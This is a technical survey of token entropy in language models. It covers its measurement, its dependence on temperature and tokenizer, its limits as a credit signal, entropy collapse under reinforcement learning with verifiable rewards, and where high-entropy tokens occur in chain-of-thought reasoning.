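# Token entropy as a signal of where language models decide, recall and err

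## What token entropy is and how it is measured

Token entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the possible next pieces of text at a given point. It is low when one continuation has nearly all the probability and high when several have a substantial share. Measuring it takes little extra computation, because the model already computes the whole distribution before each step. Researchers use it to choose which parts of a model's reasoning to train on, to look for memorised text and invented facts, and to study refusals. These uses mostly assume that unusual entropy marks the places that matter, which has to be tested empirically.

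### From scores to a distribution

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single digits. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, with about 150,000 in Alibaba's Qwen models, which appear in many entropy studies. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If two tokens hold nearly all the probability and one scores 2.2 higher than the other, it is about nine times as likely, so their probabilities are about 90% and 10%. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities and appends it to the text, and the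 model computes new scores for the next position.

Shannon entropy turns such a distribution into a single number. At position t it is

H_t = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and p is each token's probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Some papers use base 2 and report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

If only two tokens have any probability at a position and they are equally likely, each contributes 0.5 × 0.693, and the entropy is 0.693 nats. With a 90/10 split, the likelier token contributes 0.9 × 0.105 and the rarer one 0.1 × 2.303, for a total of 0.325. With a 99/1 split, the total is 0.056. In both uneven splits, most of the entropy comes from the rarer token. A flat distribution over 150,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 11.9 nats.

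Token entropy is a property of a position in the text, not of the word the model writes there. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, use "the entropy of a token" to mean the entropy of the distribution that produced it, so the same word can have a quite different entropy a few lines later.

### Surprisal, margin and semantic entropy

Surprisal is one of several quantities that come from the same probabilities as entropy and are easy to confuse with it. It is the negative log-probability of the token the model actually wrote. If a model gives one token a 90% probability and another 10%, surprisal is 0.105 nats when it writes the first and 2.303 nats when it writes the second. Entropy is the average of these two values, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so it is the same whichever token the model writes. A model can put 99% probability on a falsehood, and *Scaling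 Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns against reading either entropy or surprisal as a probability of being correct without further calibration.

The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer it to entropy because entropy also counts the tail of many unlikely tokens. A distribution with one clear favourite and a long, flat tail can have high entropy even though the next token is hardly in doubt, as in the last row of this table.

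| Next-token distribution | Entropy (nats) | Margin | Surprisal of the likeliest token | Surprisal of any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.325 | 0.80 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.056 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 90% on one token, 0.25% on each of forty others | 0.694 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 5.991 |

The first and last rows have the same entropy, but their margins are near opposite ends of the scale. Liu and colleagues generated 4,000 artificial distributions to see how much the two measures can differ, and entropy mostly ranged from 1.5 to 4.8 nats among those with a margin between 0.3 and 0.4. Real models may produce a narrower range, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that margin finds the decisive steps of an argument better than entropy does. Varentropy, the variance of the surprisal, also separates the two rows, and *Selecting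 The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for this purpose. It is zero for the coin flip and about 3.1 for the favourite with forty rivals.

Semantic entropy differs from token entropy in that it needs several complete answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to a question (ten in most of their tests), group answers that imply each other, and compute the entropy over the groups. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" then count as one answer.

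Suppose a model answering that question starts with the token "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It" with 0.3 and "France" with 0.2, and that each opening leads to an answer naming Paris. The token entropy at the first position is 1.03 nats, higher than that of a fair coin flip, and the margin is only 0.2. If the model opens with "France", the surprisal is 1.61 nats. The semantic entropy is zero because only the phrasing is in doubt.

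### From positions to whole answers

Entropy is measured at each position, but a study of wrong answers usually needs one number per answer. The simplest choice is the average over all positions. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that this takes a single generation and no comparison between answers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) computes six summaries, including the mean entropy, the highest entropy at any position and the mean over the first 20 tokens. The choice can matter a lot. In a ten-token answer where nine tokens are certain and one is equally likely to be either of two dates, the peak entropy is 0.693 nats and the mean is 0.069. Averaging over many routine words can therefore hide the one doubtful fact.

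The usual score for a detector built on such a number is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose the positive cases are two wrong answers with entropies of 1.2 and 0.4, and the negative cases are two right answers with entropies of 0.6 and 0.3. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because only the ranking counts, a detector can have a high AUROC even if its raw numbers are very inaccurate.

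### What a measurement depends on

Before applying the softmax, most systems divide every score by a setting called the temperature. A position that splits 90/10 at temperature 1 splits 75/25 at temperature 2, and its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.562 nats. At temperature 0.5 the split is about 99/1 and the entropy is 0.066 nats. The model's scores are the same in all three cases. Published values are therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the temperature, and even then the log-probabilities used may not reflect it. By default, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, returns log-probabilities from before the temperature and any other adjustment, though a setting switches to the adjusted values. A researcher who samples at temperature 0.5 and uses the default output would record 0.325 nats for a token that was drawn from a distribution with an entropy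 of 0.066.

Commercial models often return only some of the probabilities needed to calculate entropy. One of OpenAI's interfaces gives probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and only for the returned message, which leaves out hidden reasoning, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. Google's interface for Gemini also has a limit of 20, according to Dong (2025) in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Researchers handle the missing probabilities in different ways. *HALT* (2026) rescales the listed probabilities so that they sum to 1. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) puts all the missing probability into one extra bucket, which gives a lower bound on the true entropy.

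Dong's illustrative output shows how much the method of calculation can affect the entropy. The model labels a restaurant review "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, against −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". These three labels account for 99.05% of the probability. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives an entropy of 0.071 nats, while putting the remaining 0.95% in an extra bucket gives 0.124 nats, about 75% higher.

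That list had only three entries, and twenty are much better. *HALT* found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. *AdaKP* (2026) proves that if a share ε of the probability is missing, rescaling the rest understates the entropy by at most ε log |V| plus the entropy of a two-way split with probabilities ε and 1−ε, where |V| is the vocabulary size. With 5% missing and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the first term alone is about 0.6 nats, so the error could still be large, though this is the worst case, in which the missing probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary. The loss seems to be tiny for ranking whole answers. When *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) recomputed its entropy summaries for the small model Phi-3.5-mini from the full vocabulary, the AUROC typically moved by about 0.002. A top-20 list is therefore probably fine for comparing answers,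 but riskier for deciding whether one particular position crosses a threshold.

Token entropy also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Byte Language Models* (2026) proves that the total entropy of a source of text is the same under any two tokenizers, provided that each one's output determines the original text exactly, but the tokenizer changes how that total is divided among positions. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models new single tokens for stock phrases such as "Let's reconsider". In the longest phrases, which had taken 16 or more tokens, the entropy after the first token had been 79% below that of ordinary text. Turning such a phrase into one token removes a string of positions with near-zero entropy, so the average entropy per token rises even though the text itself is unchanged.

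A tokenizer can also add entropy that doesn't reflect any uncertainty about the text. When Zhao and colleagues added new tokens without filtering them, one model split its probability between two ways of encoding the same text, such as a single token for " 0" and a space followed by "0". An even split adds 0.693 nats at that position. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) recommends comparing models with a unit based on the text, such as bits per byte. Entropy per token depends on the tokenizer, so a threshold in nats that suits one model family may be wrong for another.

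Entropy also depends on who wrote the text. Any model can score any text, and in training it is common to score text that an earlier version of the model wrote. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on its own chat replies and on ordinary web pages. The median was 0.02 nats on the replies and 1.74 on the web pages. Because the two kinds of text also differ in genre and formatting, they had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, and each model then scored all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for those with about 2 billion. The base version of Llama, before chat training, showed no such gap.

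When a different model scores the same text, the ranking of positions by entropy seems to change less than the overall level of entropy. Zhao and colleagues had a second Qwen model score reasoning written by QwQ-32B. Mean entropy outside the stock phrases rose from 1.27 to 1.98 bits (0.88 to 1.37 nats), but the two models' token-by-token values still correlated at 0.77 to 0.84. Some of the rise may come from the second model making less concentrated predictions in general.

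### Chain of thought and reinforcement learning

Much of the research on token entropy concerns chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way to improve that reasoning. In RLVR, the model attempts a question several times, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. In GRPO, the most common version of RLVR, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

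The policy gradient update that follows adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Liu and colleagues object that in a 3,000-token derivation, "Let" and "=" therefore receive as much credit as the step that decides the argument. If entropy could identify the deciding steps, training could concentrate on them.

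RLVR also tends to lower average token entropy during training until the model explores few alternatives, which researchers call entropy collapse. This is a problem because the model learns from differences between attempts. If all eight attempts at a question succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Falling entropy doesn't prove that the model is learning, because the clipping rule can lower entropy even when the rewards are random, according to a 2025 result by Park and colleagues that Asvin G. and Lindsey cite.

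### Three meanings of "important"

Papers on token entropy often call high-entropy tokens "important" or "critical", and the word can stand for at least three separate questions.

One is where the model is undecided. Entropy answers this by definition, subject to the caveats above.

Entropy also doesn't show where the outcome is settled. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a question about the current British head of state. If a model first writes that the year is 2021, it will name Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it will name King Charles. The entropy at the name is close to zero because the earlier text has made the name nearly certain. Entropy can also be low at the year, even though the answer depends on it. A 95/5 split between the two years has an entropy of 0.199 nats, less than a third of that of a coin flip.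 By contrast, the choice between "Paris" and "It" has high entropy but doesn't affect the answer.

Tokens with low entropy can still hold information that later steps need. If a model writes "17 × 23 = 391" in the middle of a solution, the digits of 391 may have almost no entropy, since the earlier text determines them. The model makes no decision there, but the following lines may use the number, and deleting it could make the answer wrong.

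The term "forking token" has caused confusion because it has two meanings. Wang and colleagues use it for a token in the top 20% by entropy, which meant above 0.672 nats in their sample of reasoning by Qwen3-8B. Bigelow and colleagues use it for a token whose replacement leads to a very different outcome, which they test by having the model write many continuations from each alternative. Separate names avoid this confusion. A high-entropy token is one the model wrote at a position where entropy was among the highest, usually in the top 20%. A forking point is a position where resampling shows a sharp change in the distribution of final answers, whatever its entropy.

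## What the mathematics allows entropy to show

The entropy at a position limits how much the model's choice there can matter, as long as the model samples as usual, but high entropy doesn't show that the choice does matter. Other results break entropy into parts or describe how training changes it. All of these results rest on assumptions that are easy to forget once a training method uses the results.

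### A ceiling on influence

Suppose a model continues the same unfinished text many times. The next token O varies from run to run, and so does the outcome R, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The mutual information between them measures how much the outcome reveals about the token:

I(O; R) = H(O) − H(O | R)

The mutual information between the token and the outcome is H(O) − H(O | R), where H(O) is the token entropy and H(O | R) is the average entropy that remains once the outcome is known. Entropy can't be negative, so the mutual information can't exceed the token entropy. The two are equal only if the text so far and the outcome together determine the token. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound for RLVR by adapting a 2021 result by Arumugam and colleagues on reinforcement learning in general.

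Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(R) − H(R | O), the amount by which knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the outcome. This form is easier to calculate. A few hypothetical token positions show how far entropy and influence can differ.

If a model chooses between "so" and "thus" with equal probability and succeeds 80% of the time after either, the token entropy is 0.693 nats, but the choice provides zero information about whether the model will succeed.

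Suppose the model instead chooses with equal probability between two methods, one of which succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. The token entropy is the same as for the synonyms. The overall success rate is 50%, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Knowing the method reduces this to 0.325 nats, so the choice of method provides 0.368 nats of information about the outcome.

Finally, consider a 99/1 split in which the common token leads to success 90% of the time and the rare one always leads to failure. The overall success rate is 89.1%, and the outcome's entropy is 0.344 nats. Knowing the token reduces that entropy to 0.322 nats, so the token provides only about 0.02 nats of information about the outcome, below the ceiling of 0.056 set by the token's own entropy. Yet forcing the model to write the rare token cuts its success rate from 89.1% to zero.

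These results are consistent because mutual information weights each token by how often the model writes it, and the model writes the token that leads to failure only once in a hundred runs. He and colleagues make the related point that the bound holds for the average over draws, not for each draw. When the model does write the rare token, the probability of failure rises from 10.9% to 100%. The logarithm of that ratio is 2.22 nats, about forty times the entropy of the position. The bound therefore applies to the model's own sampling and does not limit the effect of a researcher swapping a token.

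Even for ordinary sampling, the upper bound is usually far above the true value. The information also can't exceed the entropy of the outcome, which is at most 0.693 nats for a right-or-wrong result. Token entropy above 0.693 nats therefore adds no further restriction, and the cutoff that Wang and colleagues found for their top 20% of tokens, 0.672 nats, is just below that. So the bound can rule out a large influence at low-entropy positions, but it can't rank the high-entropy ones.

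The total information about the outcome is also limited. By the chain rule for mutual information, the average contributions of successive tokens add up to the information the whole text gives about the outcome. An automatic check depends only on the text, so the text determines the outcome, and the total equals the outcome's entropy before the first token. A 1,000-token solution that averages 0.3 nats per token has 300 nats of entropy, of which at most 0.693 can concern whether the answer is right. The remaining 99.7% or more concerns other things, such as wording or the order of steps. He and colleagues therefore treat entropy as an upper limit on a token's credit, not as an estimate of it.

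The bound holds for any model and any definition of the outcome, but the entropy must come from the distribution the model sampled from, after any temperature adjustment.

### Three choices in one number

A model that writes "Wait, the total is 12" has made several choices: to write a connective at all, to use "Wait" and not "So", and to give 12 as the total. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the entropy of these choices. They first divide the vocabulary into scaffold tokens, meaning connectives, discourse markers and formatting, and content tokens, meaning everything else. If s is the total probability of the scaffold tokens, then

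H = H_b(s) + s·H_S + (1 − s)·H_C

H_b(s) is the entropy of the two-way choice between scaffold and content. H_S is the entropy among scaffold tokens alone, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, and H_C is the same for content tokens. The formula follows from treating each draw as two steps, first picking the group and then a token within it. A token's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of the two steps, and averaging over all tokens gives the three terms.

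This is a textbook identity and holds exactly for any division of the vocabulary, but choosing which tokens count as scaffold requires judgement. Papamichalis and Ruane's main list has 71 reasoning connectives plus formatting tokens, and every token not on it counts as "content".

In one example, total entropy and content entropy give opposite rankings of two positions, one at the boundary between two thoughts and the other in the middle of a calculation.

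| | Between thoughts | Mid-calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a scaffold token (s) | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Scaffold or content: H_b(s) | 0.693 | 0.098 |
| Which scaffold token: s·H_S | 0.805 | 0.033 |
| Which content token: (1 − s)·H_C | 0.042 | 1.316 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 1.540 | 1.447 |
| Content entropy H_C (nats) | 0.083 | 1.343 |

Between thoughts, the model is equally likely to write a connective or skip it, and several connectives are plausible, but what it will say if it skips the connective is nearly certain. In the middle of a calculation, it will almost certainly write content, but which content is uncertain. Total entropy is higher between thoughts, although content entropy there is about 16 times smaller. In general, the two measures rank a pair of positions differently whenever one position's lead in scaffold uncertainty (whether to write a connective, and which one)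 is larger than the other's lead in content entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane also prove that in extreme cases the top 20% of positions by total entropy and the top 20% by content entropy do not overlap.

The example is constructed, but in the small models measured, the scaffold accounts for most of the entropy at up to 41% of the highest-entropy positions. Even content entropy doesn't measure influence, because the model may only be choosing between equivalent ways of writing the same expression.

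Changing the temperature can reverse even the ranking of positions by total entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane prove this with two positions that each have three possible tokens, with scores of 0, 0 and 1 at the first and 0, 2 and 2 at the second. At temperature 1, their entropies are 0.975 and 0.885 nats. At temperature 0.5, they are 0.666 and 0.739 nats, so the second position now has the higher entropy. A list of the 20% of positions with the highest entropy can therefore change with the temperature.

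### Can connectives steer the answer?

Ignoring scaffold entropy would be a mistake if the model chooses its strategy at connectives. For example, choosing "Wait" over "So" can lead the model to run a check that changes the answer instead of going straight to a conclusion.

Papamichalis and Ruane accept that this is possible and work out how much variety in the final answers could come from connectives. They compare the full text with a censored copy that hides which scaffold token the model wrote at each position. If the censored copy is enough to determine the answer, then

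answer entropy ≤ (scaffold-or-content entropy + content entropy) + leakage

The terms in brackets are weighted as in the three-part split, averaged over the texts the model might write and summed over all positions. Leakage measures how much knowing which connectives came earlier helps to predict later entries in the censored copy. It is at least zero and at most the summed entropy of the choices between connectives.

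In their smallest example, leakage is at its maximum. A model writes "Wait" or "So" with equal probability, then always answers *a* after "Wait" and *b* after "So". The first step is certain to be scaffold and the second is fully determined, so the bracketed terms are zero. But the answer is equally likely to be *a* or *b*, which gives it 0.693 nats of entropy, all from the choice of connective. In another example, later tokens depend on whether the model wrote a connective but not on which one, so the connectives' 0.573 nats of entropy add nothing to the variety of answers.

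To find out which case is closer to real models, Papamichalis and Ruane tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They substituted different connectives and compared the distributions of the first content token that followed. The mutual information between the connective and that token was 0.81 nats (interval 0.76 to 0.85). This shows that leakage in this model is above zero, so its connectives aren't interchangeable.

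It doesn't show how large the leakage is, and Papamichalis and Ruane note that no formula links the two numbers. It also doesn't show that the choice of word affects the final answer. "Wait" and "So" may call for different next words for reasons of grammar or style, and the solution could still reach the same answer.

For long texts, the bound is too loose to show much about whether the choice of connectives accounts for the variety in final answers. The same model averaged 0.56 nats of entropy per token on grade-school maths problems, and the choice between connectives made up about 18% of that. The other 82% comes to roughly 460 nats over 1,000 tokens, far more than the few nats of variety that final answers usually have. The inequality would therefore hold whether connectives accounted for all of that variety or none of it. Measuring their effect requires experiments that change the connective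 and follow the text to its end.

### Why undecided positions tend to get larger updates

A separate argument for high-entropy tokens comes from the training update. The log-probability of the token o that the model wrote is its score minus the logarithm of the sum of e^score over the vocabulary. Its derivative is 1 − p_o with respect to the token's own score, and −p_v with respect to the score of any other token v. The policy gradient multiplies these by the advantage A, so the scores move in proportion to

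A·(1 − p_o) for the token written, and −A·p_v for every other token

Training raises the score of the written token and lowers its rivals' scores after a successful attempt, and does the reverse after a failed one. The change to the written token's score is proportional to 1 − p_o, where p_o is the probability the model gave that token. This factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.5 for one with a probability of 50%. He and colleagues average the factor over the tokens the model might write and get 1 − Σp², which is 0.5 for an even split between two tokens, 0.18 for 90/10 and 0.02 for 99/1. Positions where the probability is more evenly split therefore tend to receive larger updates, even though GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

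This is only a tendency, because a rare token at a low-entropy position gets a very large push. If its probability was 1%, the factor is 0.99. The average factor can also differ between distributions with about the same entropy. It is 0.5 for two equally likely tokens, but 0.19 when one token has a probability of 90% and forty others split the rest evenly.

A large update isn't necessarily useful either. Averaged over many attempts, the push on a token's score is the token's probability times the difference between the average advantage after that token and the average advantage over all tokens at the position. The table applies this to the positions from the start of the section, taking the advantage as the reward minus the average reward.

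| Position | Token entropy | Information about the outcome | Average factor | Average push on the better token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synonyms | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two methods | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Common token and fatal rare one | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.02 | 0.009 |

Individual training updates to the synonyms are as large as those to the methods. The synonym updates cancel out over many attempts, but in any single batch they are noise. High entropy therefore marks positions where training can change the model quickly, whether or not there is good reason for the change.

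The derivation leaves out clipping and assumes the model is still close to the version that generated the attempts. It also assumes the scores at each position can change independently. In a real network, every position shares the same weights, so an update that targets one token also changes probabilities at other positions.

### Why entropy collapses during training

The same changes in scores determine whether entropy rises or falls. When each score moves by a small amount Δz, the softmax changes each probability by p·(Δz − the average Δz). Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

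ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

where the covariance is over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Entropy falls if the scores of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones. At a 90/10 position, raising the likelier token's score by 0.1 takes entropy from 0.325 to about 0.306 nats, and raising the rarer token's score by 0.1 takes it to about 0.345.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to explain entropy collapse. Under policy-gradient training, the change in a token's score depends on its advantage, so entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages. In the paper's experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

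*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the effects into four cases. In its formula, a token counts as likely if its surprisal is below the entropy at that position.

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Failed attempt | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Although the table is symmetric, entropy usually falls because a trained model's likely tokens tend to be its better ones. At the position with the fatal rare token, for example, the average update favours the common token and lowers entropy. When the two methods are at 50% each, log p is the same for both, so the covariance is zero and the first small update hardly changes entropy. Once the better method is ahead, further updates in its favour lower entropy. If that method had started at 10%, entropy would have risen until the method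 reached 50% and then fallen. Some loss of entropy is therefore a normal part of learning which option works.

Results from training on only some of the attempts are consistent with this account. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and recorded an entropy of 0.018 nats. Entropy was 0.015 nats when they trained only on tokens from successful attempts, and 0.88 nats when they trained only on tokens from failed ones.

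Clipping adds to the fall in entropy. Under a common setting, training stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20% relative to the version of the model that wrote the attempt. A token at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach it, because going to 100% is only an 11% rise. The limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens in successful attempts, and making those tokens more likely would raise entropy. When Jin and colleagues increased the limit to 28%, entropy was 0.54 nats instead of 0.018.

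Researchers disagree about how well the covariance predicts entropy in real training. Cui and colleagues report that it matched the measured changes exactly. When Hao and colleagues tested that estimate on three models, its rank correlation with the true changes was only 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula. They attribute the poor result to an assumption that entropy is uniform across the different questions in a batch. The relation for a single position holds mathematically when steps are small enough, so the error probably comes from pooling many positions into one estimate. Papamichalis and Ruane stress that the single-position result also doesn't guarantee that shared weights, clipping or the Adam optimiser will move the scores as the simple theory assumes.

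Covariance still seems to help identify the tokens that drive the fall in entropy. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, limiting updates on high-covariance tokens, as Cui and colleagues propose, left entropy at 0.21 nats, while dropping the updates of a few randomly chosen tokens from successful attempts left it at 0.058. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was nearly identical, at 45.0% and 44.9% respectively.

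A fall in total entropy may also come from scaffold tokens rather than the reasoning. In a toy simulation by Papamichalis and Ruane, adding a reward for correct formatting changed the final entropy by 2.45 nats without changing how many valid solutions the model kept exploring. They didn't find this pattern in two training runs of a language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where entropy fell by only 0.13 nats on average and about 90% of the fall was in content tokens.

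How entropy collapses is clearer than whether the collapse limits performance. Cui and colleagues fitted the equation R = −a·e^H + b to training runs that did not control entropy, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. The equation implies that performance rises as entropy falls, reaching a ceiling of b − a when entropy hits zero. However, Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level with an adjustable bonus, and average accuracy still rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, compared with 45.0% under ordinary GRPO. Low entropy isn't always a bad sign either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which deliberately minimising entropy improved performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training runs in which some low-entropy models were improving, while accuracy in one high-entropy run only zigzagged.

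## Where high and low entropy fall in reasoning text

Most tokens in a chain of thought are nearly certain when the model writes them. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B at temperature 1 on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, and recorded the entropy at over a million positions. It was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of them, which requires one token to have at least 99% of the probability. At 20% of positions it was above 0.672 nats, about the entropy of a 60/40 split between two tokens. The near-certain half of the text therefore accounts for less than 4% of the total entropy.

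### The words at each end

Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy of each token that appeared more than 100 times. The 100 tokens with the highest averages include "wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "since" and "because", along with words that set up an argument, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". The 100 with the lowest averages are mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens connect one piece of reasoning to the next and steer the reasoning.

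The ranking shows which words tend to appear at high-entropy positions, but not which tokens fill most of those positions. A word can enter the list with little more than 100 occurrences, so the top 100 words could account for as few as 10,000 of the roughly 200,000 high-entropy tokens in the sample. The real share is probably larger, since "wait" is common in this kind of text.

A word's average entropy also hides how much its entropy varies with context. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that reason about images as well as text, points out that "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even where they mark a major turn in the argument. This is compatible with the high average for "however" in the census. For instance, a model may be almost certain to write "but" after "this would make the length negative", while at the start of a new paragraph the same word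 may be one of a dozen plausible choices.

### The same positions before and after training

The positions with high entropy change less during reinforcement learning than one might expect. Wang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and had the finished model write 16 answers to each question in six mathematics benchmarks. They then measured entropy across these answers using checkpoints from different stages of training, and compared which positions were in the top 20% for each checkpoint.

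| Training step | Overlap with the base model | Overlap with the final model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 86.67% |
| 112 | 98.70% | 86.83% |
| 160 | 93.04% | 90.64% |
| 800 | 93.03% | 90.64% |
| 864 | 87.45% | 96.61% |
| 1,360 | 86.67% | 100% |

In a 10,000-token solution, about 1,730 of the 2,000 high-entropy positions would be the same for the base model and the final one. Most of the change came in two jumps, between steps 112 and 160 and between steps 800 and 864, with almost none in between.

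Two random sets of this size would overlap by 20%, but a fairer baseline is about 40%, because any competent model has low entropy at some of the same positions, such as the end of a half-written word. The 40% figure assumes that both models are nearly certain on the same half of the text and that their high-entropy positions are random within the other half. The measured overlap is far higher, so training mostly leaves the base model's uncertainty at the same positions. This could be because those positions matter for reasoning, or because several wordings are acceptable there both before and after training.

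During training, entropy tended to rise most at positions where it was already high in the base model, and it hardly changed where it was low. This fits the update rule, which changes scores most where the probability is spread out. The increase probably depends on the training recipe, whose raised clipping limit of 28% keeps entropy up.

### How many high-entropy tokens plan

If high-entropy tokens steer the reasoning, many of them should belong to phrases that set out a plan or change it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with labels that don't use entropy. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings using a sentence-embedding model. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, on the assumption that planning language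 recurs across many problems while calculations are specific to one. Typical planning phrases are "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". They labelled every token in such phrases as planning and every other token as execution.

More than half of the planning tokens were in the top 30% by entropy, but they made up less than 10% of that group. Wang, Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that most high-entropy tokens reflect variation in phrasing or calculation that leaves the strategy unchanged.

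However, part of the asymmetry arises because planning tokens are rare. The two figures together imply that they make up less than 6% of the text, so even if every one had high entropy, they would fill at most a fifth of the top 30%. Entropy still carries some information about planning, since planning tokens are at least 1.7 times as common among high-entropy tokens as in the text overall. Entropy is a poor detector of planning mainly because of this rarity and because uncertainty has many other sources.

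The labels also bias the figure in both directions. The phrase list is not meant to be complete, so some planning ends up in the execution group. On the other hand, the planning label covers whole phrases, including words that are nearly determined once the phrase has begun. Removing a random 30% of the phrases left the study's training curves much the same, which suggests that its broad trends don't depend on particular phrases. That check doesn't test whether frequent phrases are a good proxy for planning.

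The same labels show why average entropy is a weak measure of how many strategies a model tries. Execution tokens dominate the average because there are so many of them, and the model grows more certain of them as it learns to calculate reliably. In training runs on Qwen models, token entropy fell sharply early on while the variety of planning phrases rose steadily.

### How much of the high-entropy set is scaffold

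Papamichalis and Ruane use the three-part split of entropy to identify what the model was undecided about at each position, so they don't need to decide what a word is for in each context. A position is "scaffold-driven" if the choices of whether to write a scaffold token and which one to write together contribute more entropy than the choice among content tokens. The table gives results for models that all scored the same written solutions to grade-school maths problems.

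| Model | Scaffold-driven share of the top 20% | Share of the top 20% where the text has a scaffold token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| The same, trained on more code | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 24.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.6% | 30.5% |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 25.9% | 32.9% |
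| The same, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 41.4% | 28.5% |

The share is between 0% and 3% for the older GPT-2 and Pythia models, and between 26% and 41% for models trained on mathematics or on the reasoning of a stronger model. Training on more code or doubling the parameters makes little difference. GPT-2 averages 2.89 nats per token on these solutions, against 0.49 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so its entropy on content is probably too high for connectives to stand out. The maths-trained and distilled models have somewhat higher entropy than plain Qwen2.5-1.5B, and more of it comes from the scaffold. The released models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that distillation caused the rise.

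The distilled model was also scoring solutions in a style it might not use itself. When it wrote its own, the scaffold-driven share was 34.6% on the grade-school problems and 38.7% on MATH-500, a harder set. On the grade-school problems, scaffold tokens received 28% of the model's probability on average over all positions and made up 32% of the tokens written at high-entropy positions, so they are only slightly overrepresented there. But scaffold tokens include all punctuation and whitespace, much of which is presumably predictable, so words like "wait" may be more overrepresented than the group as a whole.

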